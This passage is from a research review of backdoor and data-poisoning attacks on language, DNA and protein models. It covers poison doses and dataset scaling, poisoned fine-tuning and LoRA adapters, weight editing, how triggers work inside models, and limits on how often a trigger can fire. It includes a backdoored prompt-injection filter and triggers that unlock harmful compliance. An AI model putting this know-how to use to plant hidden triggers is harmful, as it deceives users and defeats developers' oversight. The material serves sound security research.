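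Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. Each step updates the weights according to the average error over a batch. Five hundred poisoned samples in one batch therefore produce one update, but spread over ten batches they produce ten, each building on the last. If the number of updates matters, poisoned samples have less effect when they are concentrated in a few batches. The team offers this as a hypothesis for further work and expects the effect to be small in realistic attacks. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered over the 143,000 batches of Pythia's training run, they would most likely all land in different batches.

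The number of poisoned training steps can't fully explain the results. In another experiment, the team used batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, and the attack reached a high success rate after only four such batches. If only the number of steps mattered, the main experiment's 100 scattered documents should have been plenty, since they gave about 100 poisoned steps. The two experiments used different models and payloads, but the strength of each step probably matters too, because one poisoned document in a large batch changes the weights much less than a fully poisoned batch does.

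The four-batch result was the same at checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training. The team used the same learning rate (the size of each weight change) for all three, so only the earlier training differed. Quadrupling the clean data before the poison therefore had no visible effect. A formula the team fitted to the Pythia results also includes the amount of poison but not the size of the dataset. But they warn that small changes to the data or to the operations allowed in the formula can produce a different formula.

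### Why earlier results came as percentages

Zhang and colleagues had reported their doses as percentages a year earlier. At their usual rate of 0.1% of the data, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models had gone through further training as chatbots. For the gibberish attack, they also reduced the rate in tenfold steps:

| Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Gibberish attack after chatbot training |
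|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Effective |
| 0.01% | 10 million | About as effective as at 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Effective |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | Not clearly effective |

All of these models, whatever their size, trained on the same number of tokens, 100 billion. If an attacker adds m documents of average length ℓ to a dataset of T tokens, the poisoned share is:

r = mℓ / T

When the dataset size T is fixed, the poisoned fraction r and the poisoned amount m rise and fall together, so every result in the table can be read as either a required fraction or a required amount. "An attack needs 0.001% of the data" and "an attack needs a million tokens" fit the experiment equally well. They differ only in what they imply for a dataset of another size, which is why Souly and colleagues varied T.

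The two teams' results are compatible. The 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents fall between the dose that had no clear effect and the dose that worked in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But this only weakly supports a fixed count, because the tokens' 0.00016% share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data also falls between the corresponding percentages. The teams also measured success at different points. Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor right after pretraining, while Zhang and colleagues required it to survive chatbot training.

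Koilakos and colleagues found thresholds of around 0.6% in DNA models. They trained each design on a dataset of only one size, so their results also don't show whether an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training windows or a fixed number. Their percentage is hard to compare with the much smaller 0.00016% because it counts whole windows that contain some poison, rather than poisoned tokens, and comes from models with different data and a strict test for the payload.

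*Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because its experiments varied the timing of the poison. The researchers trained 300-million-parameter versions of ProGen2 and ProtGPT2, which generate proteins as amino acid sequences. They used two triggers and three payloads, and counted an output as successful if it reproduced at least 90% of the payload.

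When 1% of the examples were poisoned throughout training, the attack's success rate passed 50% after about 5,000 poisoned examples in ProGen2 and between 5,000 and 12,500 in ProtGPT2. In other runs, the poisoned share started low and rose to only 0.1% by the end. The success rate in these runs passed 50% after fewer poisoned examples, between 200 and 700 in ProGen2, depending on the trigger and payload, and up to about 1,000 in ProtGPT2.

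Koilakos and colleagues give two possible reasons. The models had trained for longer by the time most of the poison arrived, and there was less clean training between the poison and the test. The longer training may matter more than it first appears. At a constant 1%, a model that has processed 5,000 poisoned examples has processed only 500,000 examples in total. It may still be learning what ordinary proteins look like and not yet be able to learn a backdoor, while the poison keeps accumulating. If so, 5,000 is how many poisoned examples the model had processed by the time it could learn the backdoor, and far fewer might have been enough. This is a guess, but it would explain why the reported counts tend to be high in experiments with high poisoning rates.

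### Why might the number stay constant?

The simplest explanation follows from the counting model. If a trigger never occurs in clean text, a dataset with ten times as much clean text still has no clean examples of the trigger to offset the poisoned ones.

For a trigger that does occur naturally, let f be the number of natural occurrences per token, so that n = fT. Let m₀ be the minimum number of examples a network needs to learn the backdoor without any competition. If the payload never follows the trigger naturally, the number of injected examples needed for the payload to appear with probability t would be roughly:

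m ≈ m₀ + fT × t / (1 − t)

The attack needs a constant number of poisoned samples when f is zero, because only m₀ is left, and a constant percentage when f is large, because the other term dominates and grows in proportion to T. Both descriptions can therefore be correct, for different triggers. Adding the two terms is an assumption, although the sum has the same straight-line shape that Li and colleagues found for text classifiers.

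The next table applies the formula with m₀ = 250 and t = 50%:

| Training tokens | Trigger never occurs | Once per billion tokens | Once per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 250 | 262 | 12,250 |
| 260 billion | 250 | 510 | 260,250 |
| 15 trillion | 250 | 15,250 | About 15 million |

If a trigger occurs once per billion tokens, the number of poisoned samples an attack needs only doubles across the usual range of dataset sizes in the experiment. An experiment that tests a few widely spaced doses could easily miss this increase. At 15 trillion tokens, however, the attack would need 60 times as many samples as it would with a trigger that never occurs. The number needed may therefore look constant in experiments but grow at the scale of commercial models, unless the trigger is extremely rare.

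This explanation is an inference, since Souly and colleagues did not vary how common their triggers were. The language-switch trigger was three Latin-sounding words that almost certainly appear together nowhere else. The gibberish trigger resembles a common Unix command, but people rarely write that command in capitals between angle brackets.

Researchers could test the explanation by adding the trigger to n clean documents, leaving the ordinary text after it unchanged. They would vary n and keep the model, the dataset size and the number of poisoned documents fixed. With 250 poisoned documents, the counting model gives the payload a probability of at most 50% at n = 250 and 9% at n = 2,500. If the attack worked equally well at all values of n, the explanation would be wrong. The clean and poisoned documents would have to look alike up to the trigger, or the model could learn to tell them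 apart by earlier differences in the text. The researchers could then enlarge the dataset while keeping f constant, to see whether the required number of poisoned documents grows with it.

Souly and colleagues also raise a rival explanation. Extra clean data might weaken the poison, but larger models learn more from each example, so the two effects might cancel out. Their main experiment can't separate these effects because larger models always had more data.

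Other results show that larger models can be easier to poison. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison, so the number and percentage of poisoned samples did not change with model size. With the trigger based on file paths, the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

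The best evidence against cancellation comes from the models that Souly and colleagues trained on half and double the usual amount of data. At a fixed model size, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents for all three amounts. But they tested only a fourfold range of data, and only in the two smaller model sizes.

### When more clean data does dilute rare text

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a study of memorisation, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Wei and colleagues inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating each text up to 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The inserted material made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger. Models memorised a text better from the smaller dataset at the same number of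 repetitions. Wei and colleagues conclude that a text's frequency relative to the size of the dataset determines memorisation, and they recommend diluting sensitive text with more data.

This is a problem for the simplest explanation. The team removed clean documents that matched the inserted texts, so, as with a rare trigger, almost nothing in the clean data competed with the texts as a whole. But adding clean data still weakened their effect.

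Looking at smaller pieces of text is one way to reconcile the results. A biography contains ordinary phrases such as "was born in", which occur millions of times in clean data with other continuations. Removing documents that match the biography does not remove these phrases. If a model partly relies on them to predict the next word, n is large and grows with the dataset. A unique trigger, by contrast, gives the model a feature in its context that always indicates the payload.

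Forgetting is another possibility. Wei and colleagues also trained six models with texts inserted at different stages of pretraining, and found that models can forget a text if they do not keep seeing it. In a dataset five times as large, five times as much other text separates one repetition from the next. A backdoor may be harder to forget because every poisoned document reinforces the same simple rule, while each biography contains details that appear nowhere else.

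The way each effect is measured may also explain part of the difference. A gibberish backdoor that raises perplexity by 400 could lose half its strength and still count as a full success, whereas a measure of how well a model remembers a passage would show such a loss. Nobody appears to have put a backdoor and a set of unique passages into the same models and then enlarged the dataset, so these explanations are speculative, and a constant count may not apply to everything an attacker might want a model to learn.

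### How overall damage depends on the poison rate

The percentage clearly matters for the damage that poison does to a model's general performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1

They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, and found that the damage roughly followed a power of the poison rate ε:

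Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Both C and the exponent a changed with model size and over the course of training, and a was generally not a whole number.

This is surprising because a simple argument gives an exponent of 2. Training on poisoned data minimises 1 − ε times the loss on clean data plus ε times the loss on the poison. For small ε, the weights that minimise this sum lie at a distance proportional to ε from the weights that minimise the clean loss. Near its minimum, the clean loss rises with the square of that distance, so the damage should grow as ε², and a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the losses are smooth enough and the minimum is not flat in any direction.

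The exponent is different in a simplified regression model where rare, very large examples carry much of the useful information. The learner caps the influence of any single example at τ. Lowering τ reduces the poison's influence but also discards useful information from the large clean examples. The best τ depends on ε, and this dependence changes the exponent.

The result also depends on how much data there is for each parameter. In the following table, q describes how quickly large examples become rare, with a higher q meaning fewer of them:

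| Data per parameter | Exponent a | At q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | q / (q + 2) | 0.5 |
| Ample | 2 − 2/q | 1 |

At q = 2, reducing the poison rate a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold when data is limited, but a hundredfold when it is ample. In the simplified model, each example affects only one parameter. When data is limited, a parameter has only a few clean examples, so one poisoned example can change it a lot, and the poison rate determines how many parameters this happens to. When data is ample, every parameter has many clean examples to dilute the poison. Rare contexts are easier to poison for a similar reason.

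The theory does not predict whether a backdoor will work. Halder and colleagues did not measure attack success, and they used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do. Their results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues. If a dataset grows while the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, the poison rate falls and the overall damage should become negligible, but the model can still produce gibberish after the trigger. Clean test text almost never contains the trigger, so the model's behavior after it has almost no effect on Δ.

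The link from the regression model to language models is also tentative. It treats the limited length of training as a kind of cap and assumes that some directions in weight space would take extremely long to learn. Halder and colleagues caution that the power law may not hold for very small poison rates, so extending it down to 0.00016% would be risky.

### Larger models and more complex payloads

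No published experiment has tested 250 poisoned documents at the scale of the largest commercial models. In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up about 0.000003% of the text, less than one-fiftieth of the lowest share at which Souly and colleagues' attack worked. *Gaperon* (2025) comes closest on model size. To let others study backdoors, its developers put harmless language-switching triggers into the pretraining data of English-French models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the smallest model and more than 98% of the time in the other two. This confirms that poisoned pretraining data can install a backdoor in a model nearly twice as large as Souly and colleagues' largest, but it does not show how few documents would have been enough.

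More demanding payloads may need much more poison. Gibberish and a switch to German are easy to learn, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety training. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but 100 million poisoned tokens did not measurably increase unsafe answers after safety training. The poison still affected the models, as the trigger often made them produce repetitive nonsense. The team suggests that its models may not have been capable enough to answer such requests coherently.

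Hu and colleagues looked for the lowest effective dose for their agents, using the 4-billion-parameter model and the trigger made of unusual symbols. They tested the finished agent, after three further stages of clean training:

| Poisoned share | Poisoned documents | Prompts with at least one malicious command in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | About 50,000 | 0.8% |
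| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so even 2,500 documents had some effect. But the attack was far weaker than at 0.1%, and 2,500 documents probably don't really work better than 50,000. Each row comes from a single training run, and runs vary a lot. At 0.1%, the run shown here reached 20.0%, while the average over three runs was 10.5%.

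The 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. The more complex payload may explain the difference, but the later training could also have weakened the backdoor, and the trigger was in a block of text unrelated to the task.

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs also depends on their content. Hu and colleagues compared documents that state the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose with documents that show it in example conversations. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data, with the file-path trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with the prose documents and 3.2% with the conversations. A count such as 250 is therefore specific to the kind of document and the payload. Their payload was a fixed command that the model could memorise,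 and they leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that has to adapt to the situation, such as inserting a different security flaw into each program an agent edits.

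## How can a model that is already trained be altered?

An attacker who has no influence over pretraining can start from a finished model instead. The possible routes require different kinds of access:

| Route | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | A way to get some examples into a dataset that someone else trains on |
| Poisoned adapter | A copy of the original model, and users who download the attacker's add-on for it |
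| Weight editing | A copy of the original model, and users who download the altered version |

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model that refuses most harmful requests, to comply with them when a trigger followed. Their data contained ordinary instructions with good answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and harmful answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples.

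They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A backdoor that switches the answer to German passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The harmful-compliance backdoor took more poisoned samples in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Llama. They could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

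The formula that the team fitted to the Llama results shows how weak the effect of dataset size is. If S is the attack success rate, m the number of poisoned samples and D the size of the dataset, it can be written as:

ln S = ln 0.86 − 0.86ᵐ × ln D

The formula depends on the dataset size D only through ln D, and each poisoned sample shrinks that term by 14%. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises ln D by two-thirds, which three or four more poisoned samples would offset. With the equivalent formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, it would take about five more. These formulas are better for trends than for absolute numbers. The GPT-3.5-turbo formula predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned samples, well below what the team measured.

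The samples that increased a hundredfold were ordinary instructions, which contain neither the trigger nor harmful requests. In the counting model they don't compete with the poison, so we should expect them to make little difference. The refusals compete with it more directly, but the team always used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned samples. The experiment does not show whether the attack would still work if there were thousands of refusals and only 50 poisoned samples, as there might be in a developer's safety data.

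The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned samples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate and 20 at the highest, which was 16 times as large.

The order of the data also mattered. In Llama, 100 or more poisoned samples worked well at the end of fine-tuning but 20 did not, although 20 at the beginning could still have an effect. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suspect that ordinary fine-tuning makes the backdoor harder to learn. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, larger amounts of poison at the end also did little, because the weights were hardly changing by then.

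### Unlocking what a model can already do

The poisoned examples do not have to contain the harmful output. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on data in which the only answer to a triggered request was "Sure". The fine-tuned models often produced "Sure" followed by a harmful answer. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers levelled off at around 80% beyond about 50 poisoned examples, and stayed below 15% without the trigger. This threshold, like the one for the "Sure" reply itself, hardly depended on the size of the model or the dataset.

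GPT-3.5-turbo learned to say "Sure" after a similar number of examples, but then it stopped, and almost none of its answers were harmful. Tan and colleagues suggest that its more extensive safety training separated agreeing to a request from carrying it out. They did not look inside either model, so other explanations are possible. OpenAI's service may train models differently, or the model may have learned to stop after one word because it was trained on one-word answers.

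Llama, at least, could already answer harmful requests, and about 50 examples were enough to link the trigger to that ability. This may be why fine-tuning attacks need so few examples. It would also help explain why the model's other behaviour can survive, since a small change to when the model uses one ability doesn't affect most of its other abilities.

### How much damage does fine-tuning do?

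Behaviour without the trigger does not always survive intact, but the poison is not necessarily to blame. Souly and colleagues compared the original Llama model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on 1,000 clean samples and one on 1,000 samples of which 100 were poisoned:

| Test (100 questions each) | Original | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
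| Hard science questions, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Physical common sense, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Both fine-tuned models did much worse than the original, and the clean one did worst on the three knowledge tests. The team attributes part of the drop to the question format, because the fine-tuning data had no multiple-choice questions and the models often failed to answer with a letter. They think the poisoned model may have kept more of its abilities because its training data was more varied. A developer who compared the poisoned model with a clean fine-tuned one would therefore see nothing suspicious in its knowledge scores, but might notice the extra refusals.

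An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model, to call any film review negative if it contained a trigger. The model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by 25% to 29%, whether they used 15 reviews or all 67,349. More training examples barely increased the damage, so most of it probably came from fine-tuning on a single narrow task. The attack success rate rose from 74% with 15 reviews to 99% with all of them.

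### Poisoned adapters

An adapter is a small set of weights added to a finished model to change its behaviour. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

The number of columns in B is the adapter's rank. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Developers can therefore share adapters as small files, which users download and combine with the original model.

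*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) considers an attacker who publishes such a file for a useful task. The attacker controls the training examples and settings but cannot change the original model or what users type. The adapter in the experiments turns Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts containing instructions meant to hijack an AI application. The backdoor makes the filter label an injection as harmless when the injection begins with the trigger.

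Lelle added the poisoned examples to 546 clean ones:

| Poisoned examples | Triggered injections labelled harmless | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |

The rows for 15 and 20 are averages over three runs, and the others are single runs. The test set has only 60 injections, so a backdoor that fails a few percent of the time could still score 100%.

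Lelle's count of 25 poisoned examples is also not fully comparable with the other fine-tuning results, because the training data was repeated. Souly et al. and Tan et al. used each Llama training example once. Lelle's training run had up to 200 steps of 16 examples, enough to go through the data five or six times, so the model processed poisoned examples about 140 times in total.

A smaller adapter weakened the backdoor but not performance on the legitimate task. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 95% to 97%. A larger original model needed fewer poisoned examples: five gave 58% success in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Lelle poisoned only the data and trained the adapter in the usual way, so an attacker who also changed the training procedure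 might do better.

The altered model keeps its ordinary accuracy mainly because most of the training examples are clean. Leaving the original weights W fixed doesn't guarantee this, since the adapter changes the calculation for every input, with or without the trigger. But it does make the alteration reversible, because removing the adapter restores the original model unless someone has permanently merged the adapter into W.

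### A poisoned adapter for a DNA model

Koilakos and colleagues tested whether an adapter could make a model produce a much longer payload. They trained a rank-16 adapter for the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 50,000 windows of human DNA centred on variants from ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their medical significance. Of these windows, 17,196 overlapped regions where the protein CTCF binds, and the team poisoned a growing share of them. The trigger was again the CTCF site, and the payload was again a long run of the letter A. An output counted as a success only if all 520 generated letters were A.

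| Poisoned windows (of 50,000) | Share of all windows | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 516 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 860 | 1.7% | 11.8% |
| 1,720 | 3.4% | 76.0% |
| 3,439 | 6.9% | 91.4% |
| 17,196 | 34.4% | 99.6% |

The adapted model never produced the payload on ordinary DNA without the trigger at any dose, but at high doses it sometimes produced the payload after natural sequences that resemble the trigger.

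The 1,720 windows are far more than Lelle's 25 examples, but Lelle's payload is only a choice between two labels. They are also a larger percentage than the roughly 0.6% that the small Evo 2 model needed in pretraining, though fewer than the several thousand poisoned windows that run had processed by then. The team used only one size of fine-tuning dataset, so their results can't show whether an adapter needs a fixed number of poisoned windows or a fixed percentage.

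They also tried an attack that used no trigger and left the sequence model unaltered. They used Evo 2 to convert variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, into lists of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on these lists to predict which variants damage the gene. They then flipped the labels of variants in one part of the gene. They measured accuracy as the probability that the classifier ranks a random damaging variant above a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

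Accuracy in that part of the gene fell gradually, from 0.849 with correct labels to 0.826 with 10% flipped and 0.732 with 60% flipped. With all labels flipped, it fell to 0.415 there but only to 0.791 in another part of the gene. There was no sharp threshold of the kind seen with triggers, which makes sense because without a trigger to set the poisoned examples apart, the correct labels of similar variants counteract each wrong label.

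### Editing the weights directly

Weight editing skips most or all of the training. It grew out of methods for correcting single facts in a language model, which treat part of the model as a memory of keys and values. A key is the list of numbers, or vector, that represents a context, such as "The CEO of Apple is". A value is the vector that leads the model to the answer, "Tim Cook". A weight matrix W converts one into the other:

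Wk = v

To change the fact, an editor looks for a small change Δ to the matrix that gives a new value v′ for this key and leaves the values for other keys nearly the same:

(W + Δ)k = v′, but (W + Δ)k₂ ≈ Wk₂ for any other key k₂

The second condition holds when Δk₂ is close to zero, which is easiest to achieve if k₂ points in a very different direction from k. The model's other behaviour can therefore stay the same even though every prediction uses the edited matrix. A backdoor uses the trigger as the key and the payload as the value. A rare trigger probably helps here too, if its key resembles few of the keys that occur in normal use.

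A trigger is harder to edit into a model than a fact, because its key changes with the text around it. *BadEdit* therefore uses several examples of the trigger in different contexts, and includes clean examples to protect normal behaviour. It reports success rates of up to 100% with 15 examples and about two minutes of computing, and only small side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of examples reached 74% and lowered the score on the unrelated test far more. *MEGen* (2024) also reports high success rates, for an edited Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. The model's scores on clean inputs changed only slightly, and rose a little on one test of factual knowledge.

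In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a general-purpose language model worked out the edits. After a model called Astra edited ResNet-18, a small image classifier, the trigger worked on every test image. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.43 percentage points to 90.53%, and the false-positive rate rose from 1.11% to 1.76%. For a Qwen language model, accuracy on clean inputs changed from 72.7% to 73.4%, and the false-positive rate from 1.45% to 1.55%. The paper claims only that such edits are feasible. Its figures describe the edited models it tested, so they do not measure how often a new request for an edit would succeed.

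All these figures depend on what the researchers chose to test. An edit could disturb keys that none of the tests use, and the measured average change could still be small.

### How does a trigger work inside the model?

The most detailed account of how a backdoor works inside a model is of one planted during pretraining. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, which has a trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) that switches it from English to French.

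Gaperon-8B has 32 layers and keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token in the context. Each layer adds to these vectors, first through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and then through a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the final token's vector determines the prediction for the next token.

To find out which parts the trigger depends on, the team used activation patching. They ran the model with the trigger and saved its internal values, and then ran it again with the trigger replaced by random noise, which mostly stopped the switch to French. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal value from the first run. They measured how strongly the model favoured French over English words in each run, and calculated how much of the trigger's effect came back:

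recovery = (patched − noisy) / (original − noisy) × 100%

A recovery of 100% means that restoring the part was enough to bring back the whole effect. Restoring a part is an intervention, so it shows that the part can cause the output, whereas measuring the model's internal values shows only that they correlate with the output.

**Detection.** Restoring the last token's vector had little effect in the earliest layers and nearly the full effect after layer 7. In the layers between, many attention heads gather information from the nine trigger tokens into the last one. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. The same heads had almost no effect when the nine tokens were scrambled.

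The starting point of this process is less certain. Random noise often made the model produce garbage instead of normal English, so the team repeated some of the tests with common English words in place of the trigger. The results in later layers hardly changed, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. The team thinks the noise had also disrupted the heads in the next few layers.

Kulumba and colleagues then did the reverse, replacing the last token's vector in a normal run with the one from the noisy run. This removed the trigger's effect, whichever layer they did it in. They conclude that the whole signal passes through this position.

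That result is almost inevitable in the earliest layers, where the replacement damages part of the trigger itself, and in the last layer, where it changes the vector that determines the output. It is more informative for the middle layers, where it means that the model does not recover the signal from the earlier trigger tokens. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting those earlier tokens made little difference. But the last position also carries everything else the model needs to predict the next word, and corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense, so this method can't disable a backdoor without risking damage to the rest of the output.

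The evidence for the "latent detour" in the paper's title comes from probes, simple classifiers that Kulumba and colleagues trained to predict from a vector whether the text is French or English. The probes classified natural French correctly in every layer. But for English text followed by the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, and close to 1 only at the very end. The team infers that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that normally distinguishes French from English.

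The interventions show that the signal is present in these layers, and the probes show that a classifier trained on ordinary French misses it. Neither result shows that the signal's direction is at right angles to the direction for ordinary French. The team tried to check this, but the ordinary French direction was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so they had no stable direction to compare the signal with. The probes were also trained on only 30 pairs of sentences.

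Restoring the MLP in the last layer brought back about 62% of the effect, far more than restoring any other single part. This MLP appears to turn the signal into a preference for French words. The attention heads in layer 17 contributed another 22% on average, but the amount varied a lot between prompts. Follow-up tests did not explain the heads' role.

### Does a backdoor use its own machinery?

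In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon models of three sizes and concluded that the triggers use parts the model already has. They used patching to find the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger and the ten that matter most when the text is naturally in French or German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared five heads for French and six for German. Across all three sizes, they shared at least three, while random choice would give less than one on average.

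The two papers are partly compatible. A trigger could send its signal through the middle layers in an unusual form and still use the model's normal components for French at the end. But the heads that overlap most clearly for French are in layers 27 and 30, and Kulumba and colleagues report that no part of the model adds anything useful to the signal between layers 8 and 30, apart from an unexplained contribution from layer 17. The teams used different prompts, replacement values and measures of success, any of which could explain the disagreement.

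Lasnier and colleagues also removed the shared heads. This made both natural German and the German text after the trigger harder for the model to predict. For French, removing the heads had no significant effect in the two larger models, so the switch to French does not seem to depend on them, even though they can carry the signal. The team suggests that French is almost a default for models trained on so much of it.

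Both papers study a language switch planted in pretraining, and Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that backdoors added by fine-tuning work the same way. Lelle's patching experiments on the prompt-injection filter suggest some differences. The most important parts were MLPs in the middle and later layers, rather than mainly the one in the last layer. Patching the "down projection" matrix in these MLPs cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%.

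Poisoning had changed a different matrix, the "gate projection", the most, and patching it left a response of 10%. The size of a weight change is therefore an imperfect guide to what causes the backdoor. The down projection is also the matrix W in the key-value account of weight editing, so poisoned training and direct editing may install a backdoor in much the same place, but nobody appears to have compared them in the same model.

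## What limits how often a trigger can fire?

An attacker may want a trigger that comes up often in ordinary use, so that the payload reaches many people without further effort. Clean examples of the same context, damage to the model's average predictions and the developer's tests each set an upper limit on how often the trigger can come up. Each limit can be derived with elementary arithmetic.

### The data budget

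In the counting model, an attacker needs m = n(t − q)/(1 − t) injected examples to give the payload a probability of t after a context that occurs n times in the clean data, where q is the payload's natural rate there. Solving for n gives the most common context that m examples can take over:

n ≤ m(1 − t) / (t − q)

The next table uses q = 0 and m = 250, the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor.

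| Probability of the payload (t) | Highest natural count (n) | Natural firings (n × t) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,250 | 225 |
| 50% | 250 | 125 |
| 90% | 27 | 24 |
| 99% | 2 | 2 |

The last column is the number of times the payload would appear if the model predicted one token at every position in its own clean training data. When q = 0, this number is at most m(1 − t), which is always less than m. Each poisoned example therefore produces less than one natural firing over that much text, whatever t the attacker chooses.

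The ceiling on visit frequency per token depends on the size of the dataset. For t = 50%, 250 occurrences is about one per billion tokens in a dataset of 260 billion tokens, and one per 60 billion in a dataset of 15 trillion.

The true ceiling is probably lower, because a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a backdoor even without competition. If that minimum is 250, an attacker with 250 examples has none left to outweigh natural occurrences of the trigger. But the text classifiers described earlier needed only about a fortieth of the poison predicted by counting examples, so the ceiling can be too low when the payload only has to outweigh one alternative.

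The count n covers only the contexts that the network actually responds to, which may be far rarer than the trigger word itself.

The ceiling is loose for fine-tuning because the datasets are small. With 50 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, a trigger with t = 50% could occur naturally in 50 of the clean examples, or about 5% of them. If real requests resemble those examples, the backdoor could fire on one request in 40. The ceiling doesn't apply to someone who edits the weights directly, since no clean examples compete with the edit.

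*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* bounds a poisoned model's error on clean and on triggered inputs for a finite amount of data, and finds the same kind of trade-off. A larger share of poisoned data strengthens the backdoor but harms performance on clean inputs. Moving the triggered inputs further from the clean data eases this trade-off, much as lowering n does in the counting model.

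### The loss budget

A backdoor also makes a model worse at predicting clean text that happens to contain the trigger. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much worse. If p(x | c) is the true probability of token x after context c, and M(x | c) is the model's probability, then:

KL(c) = Σₓ p(x | c) ln [p(x | c) / M(x | c)]

This is the average extra log loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones, and it is never negative. With v(c) as the visit frequency of context c per token, the excess loss is:

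excess loss = Σ_c v(c) × KL(c)

Suppose the payload naturally follows the trigger with probability q and the attacker raises this to t. The cheapest way to do so is to shrink the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion, which costs:

KL = q ln(q / t) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q) / (1 − t)]

For q near 0, this is simply −ln(1 − t). Raising the payload to 99% then costs at least 4.6 nats at every visit, because every token that would normally follow now has a hundredth of its former probability. No term in the sum is negative, so the trigger alone cannot contribute more than the total. If the model's excess loss is below 0.001 nats per token, then:

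v ≤ 0.001 / 4.6 ≈ 1 token in 4,600

A weaker backdoor adds less loss per visit, so its trigger can be more common. At t = 50%, each visit adds 0.69 nats, and the trigger can occur at most about once in 700 tokens. Payloads that were already likely also add less loss. Raising one from 50% to 99% adds 1.6 nats per visit. For a payload that never occurs naturally, each visit adds −ln(1 − t) nats, which is at least t, so the rate at which the backdoor fires, v × t, can't exceed the excess loss per token. An excess loss of 0.001 nats per token allows at most one firing per 1,000 tokens.

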